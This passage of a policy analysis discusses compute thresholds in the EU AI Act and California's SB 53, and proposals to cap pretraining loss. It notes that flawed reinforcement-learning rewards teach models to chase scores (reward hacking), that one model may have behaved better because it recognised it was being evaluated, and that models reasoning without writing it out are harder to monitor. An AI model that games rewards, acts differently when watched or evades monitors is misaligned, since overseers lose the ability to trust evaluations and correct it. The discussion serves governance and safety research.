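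Those reasons do not determine which way the threshold should move. If the Commission wants to keep covering models as capable as GPT-4, the threshold should fall. But the Act is aimed at capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, and if frontier training runs keep growing, the compute needed to match them rises. The Commission can also handle exceptions individually. It can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of business users, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

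California's legislature reserved the power to change SB 53's threshold. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and covered developers. The threshold was still 10^26 in December 2026.

The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. All three considerations favour raw compute over effective compute. The department could still recommend a lower number or a different developer test, but its annual recommendation has no effect unless the legislature acts on it. At a catch-up rate of 6× a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2.4 during a delay of only six months.

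### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a limit for pretraining loss, alongside other measurements, and commit not to go below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

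Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text. The company's unreleased model was at 0.732. OpenAI would enter that range in about two and a half months at the 2026 pace measured by Cotra and Denain, or in nearly ten months at its average pace from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

A limit on pretraining loss does not weaken as training becomes more efficient, because it applies to the result of pretraining, however much compute was used. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, speaking personally, called it much better than compute in this respect. According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that loss summarises broad ability in one number, saturates less than benchmarks do, and can provide warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

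Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would miss what reinforcement learning adds. A limit at 0.89 on OpenAI's text would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan thinks loss indicates roughly the least a model can do, but not the most.

Kaplan's second concern is that developers could game the loss. Some training choices change it without changing the finished model much, so a developer could use them to make its loss look worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. But to lower a score such as the ECI, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

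*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to words containing that letter. Auditors would easily notice this trick. To find subtler ones, they might have to read the training code and data, then train the model further to see whether its loss quickly improved. They could also have difficulty telling gaming from a legitimate change, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

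Even honestly reported loss figures can be hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. With 20% more tokens, a loss of 0.732 would become 0.61 for an equally good model, well past Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, but it would have to stay out of every company's training data.

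Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining could make AI less safe. Labs would have a reason to use smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, or to move next-token prediction into the later stage of training. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model to seek a high score instead of doing the intended task. According to 机器之心, some recently reported alignment incidents involved faulty environments.

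In support, Kaplan published misbehaviour scores from automated audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Lower scores are better.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the test. The comparison suggests that a stronger base helps when models have similar post-training, but it doesn't directly test his concern. To do that, Anthropic would have to apply different amounts of reinforcement learning to bases of different strength.

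However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects the models used as monitors to improve too. He considers it riskier to cap pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted.

Larsen and colleagues warn that if researchers keep finding better methods while a cap stops developers from using them in frontier models, unused improvements will build up. With algorithmic progress of 6× a year, a developer could gain about 0.3 capability units without extra compute as soon as the cap was lifted after a one-year pause. Someone could also leak or steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit with an independent adjudicator, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare, but they would prefer to restrict pretraining research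 as well.

Their other doubt, which is harder to answer, is that existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, developers could stay within a loss limit and still reach the capability it was meant to delay.

### Testing capability or regulating the developer

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability score measured after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models. He also supports a waiting period between the end of training and the use of a new frontier model in AI research.

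A capability test measures what the law is trying to control, so efficiency gains don't make it obsolete. It covers gains from better data, distillation and reinforcement learning without anyone having to separate them. However, it can't be run until the model exists, and a low score may mean the testers failed to draw out the model's abilities or the model performed worse because it detected the test. The law also still needs an indirect trigger to determine who gets tested and when.

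A law could also cover companies based on their revenue or research spending. Neither depends on how efficiently a company trains one model, and both are easier to audit than an efficiency multiplier. SB 53 already uses revenue, but only for companies that have also trained a model above 10^26 operations. If either condition were enough, the law would keep covering a large developer even if its frontier models needed less compute each year. It would still miss a company with little revenue that distilled a dangerous model from another developer's in a modest training run.
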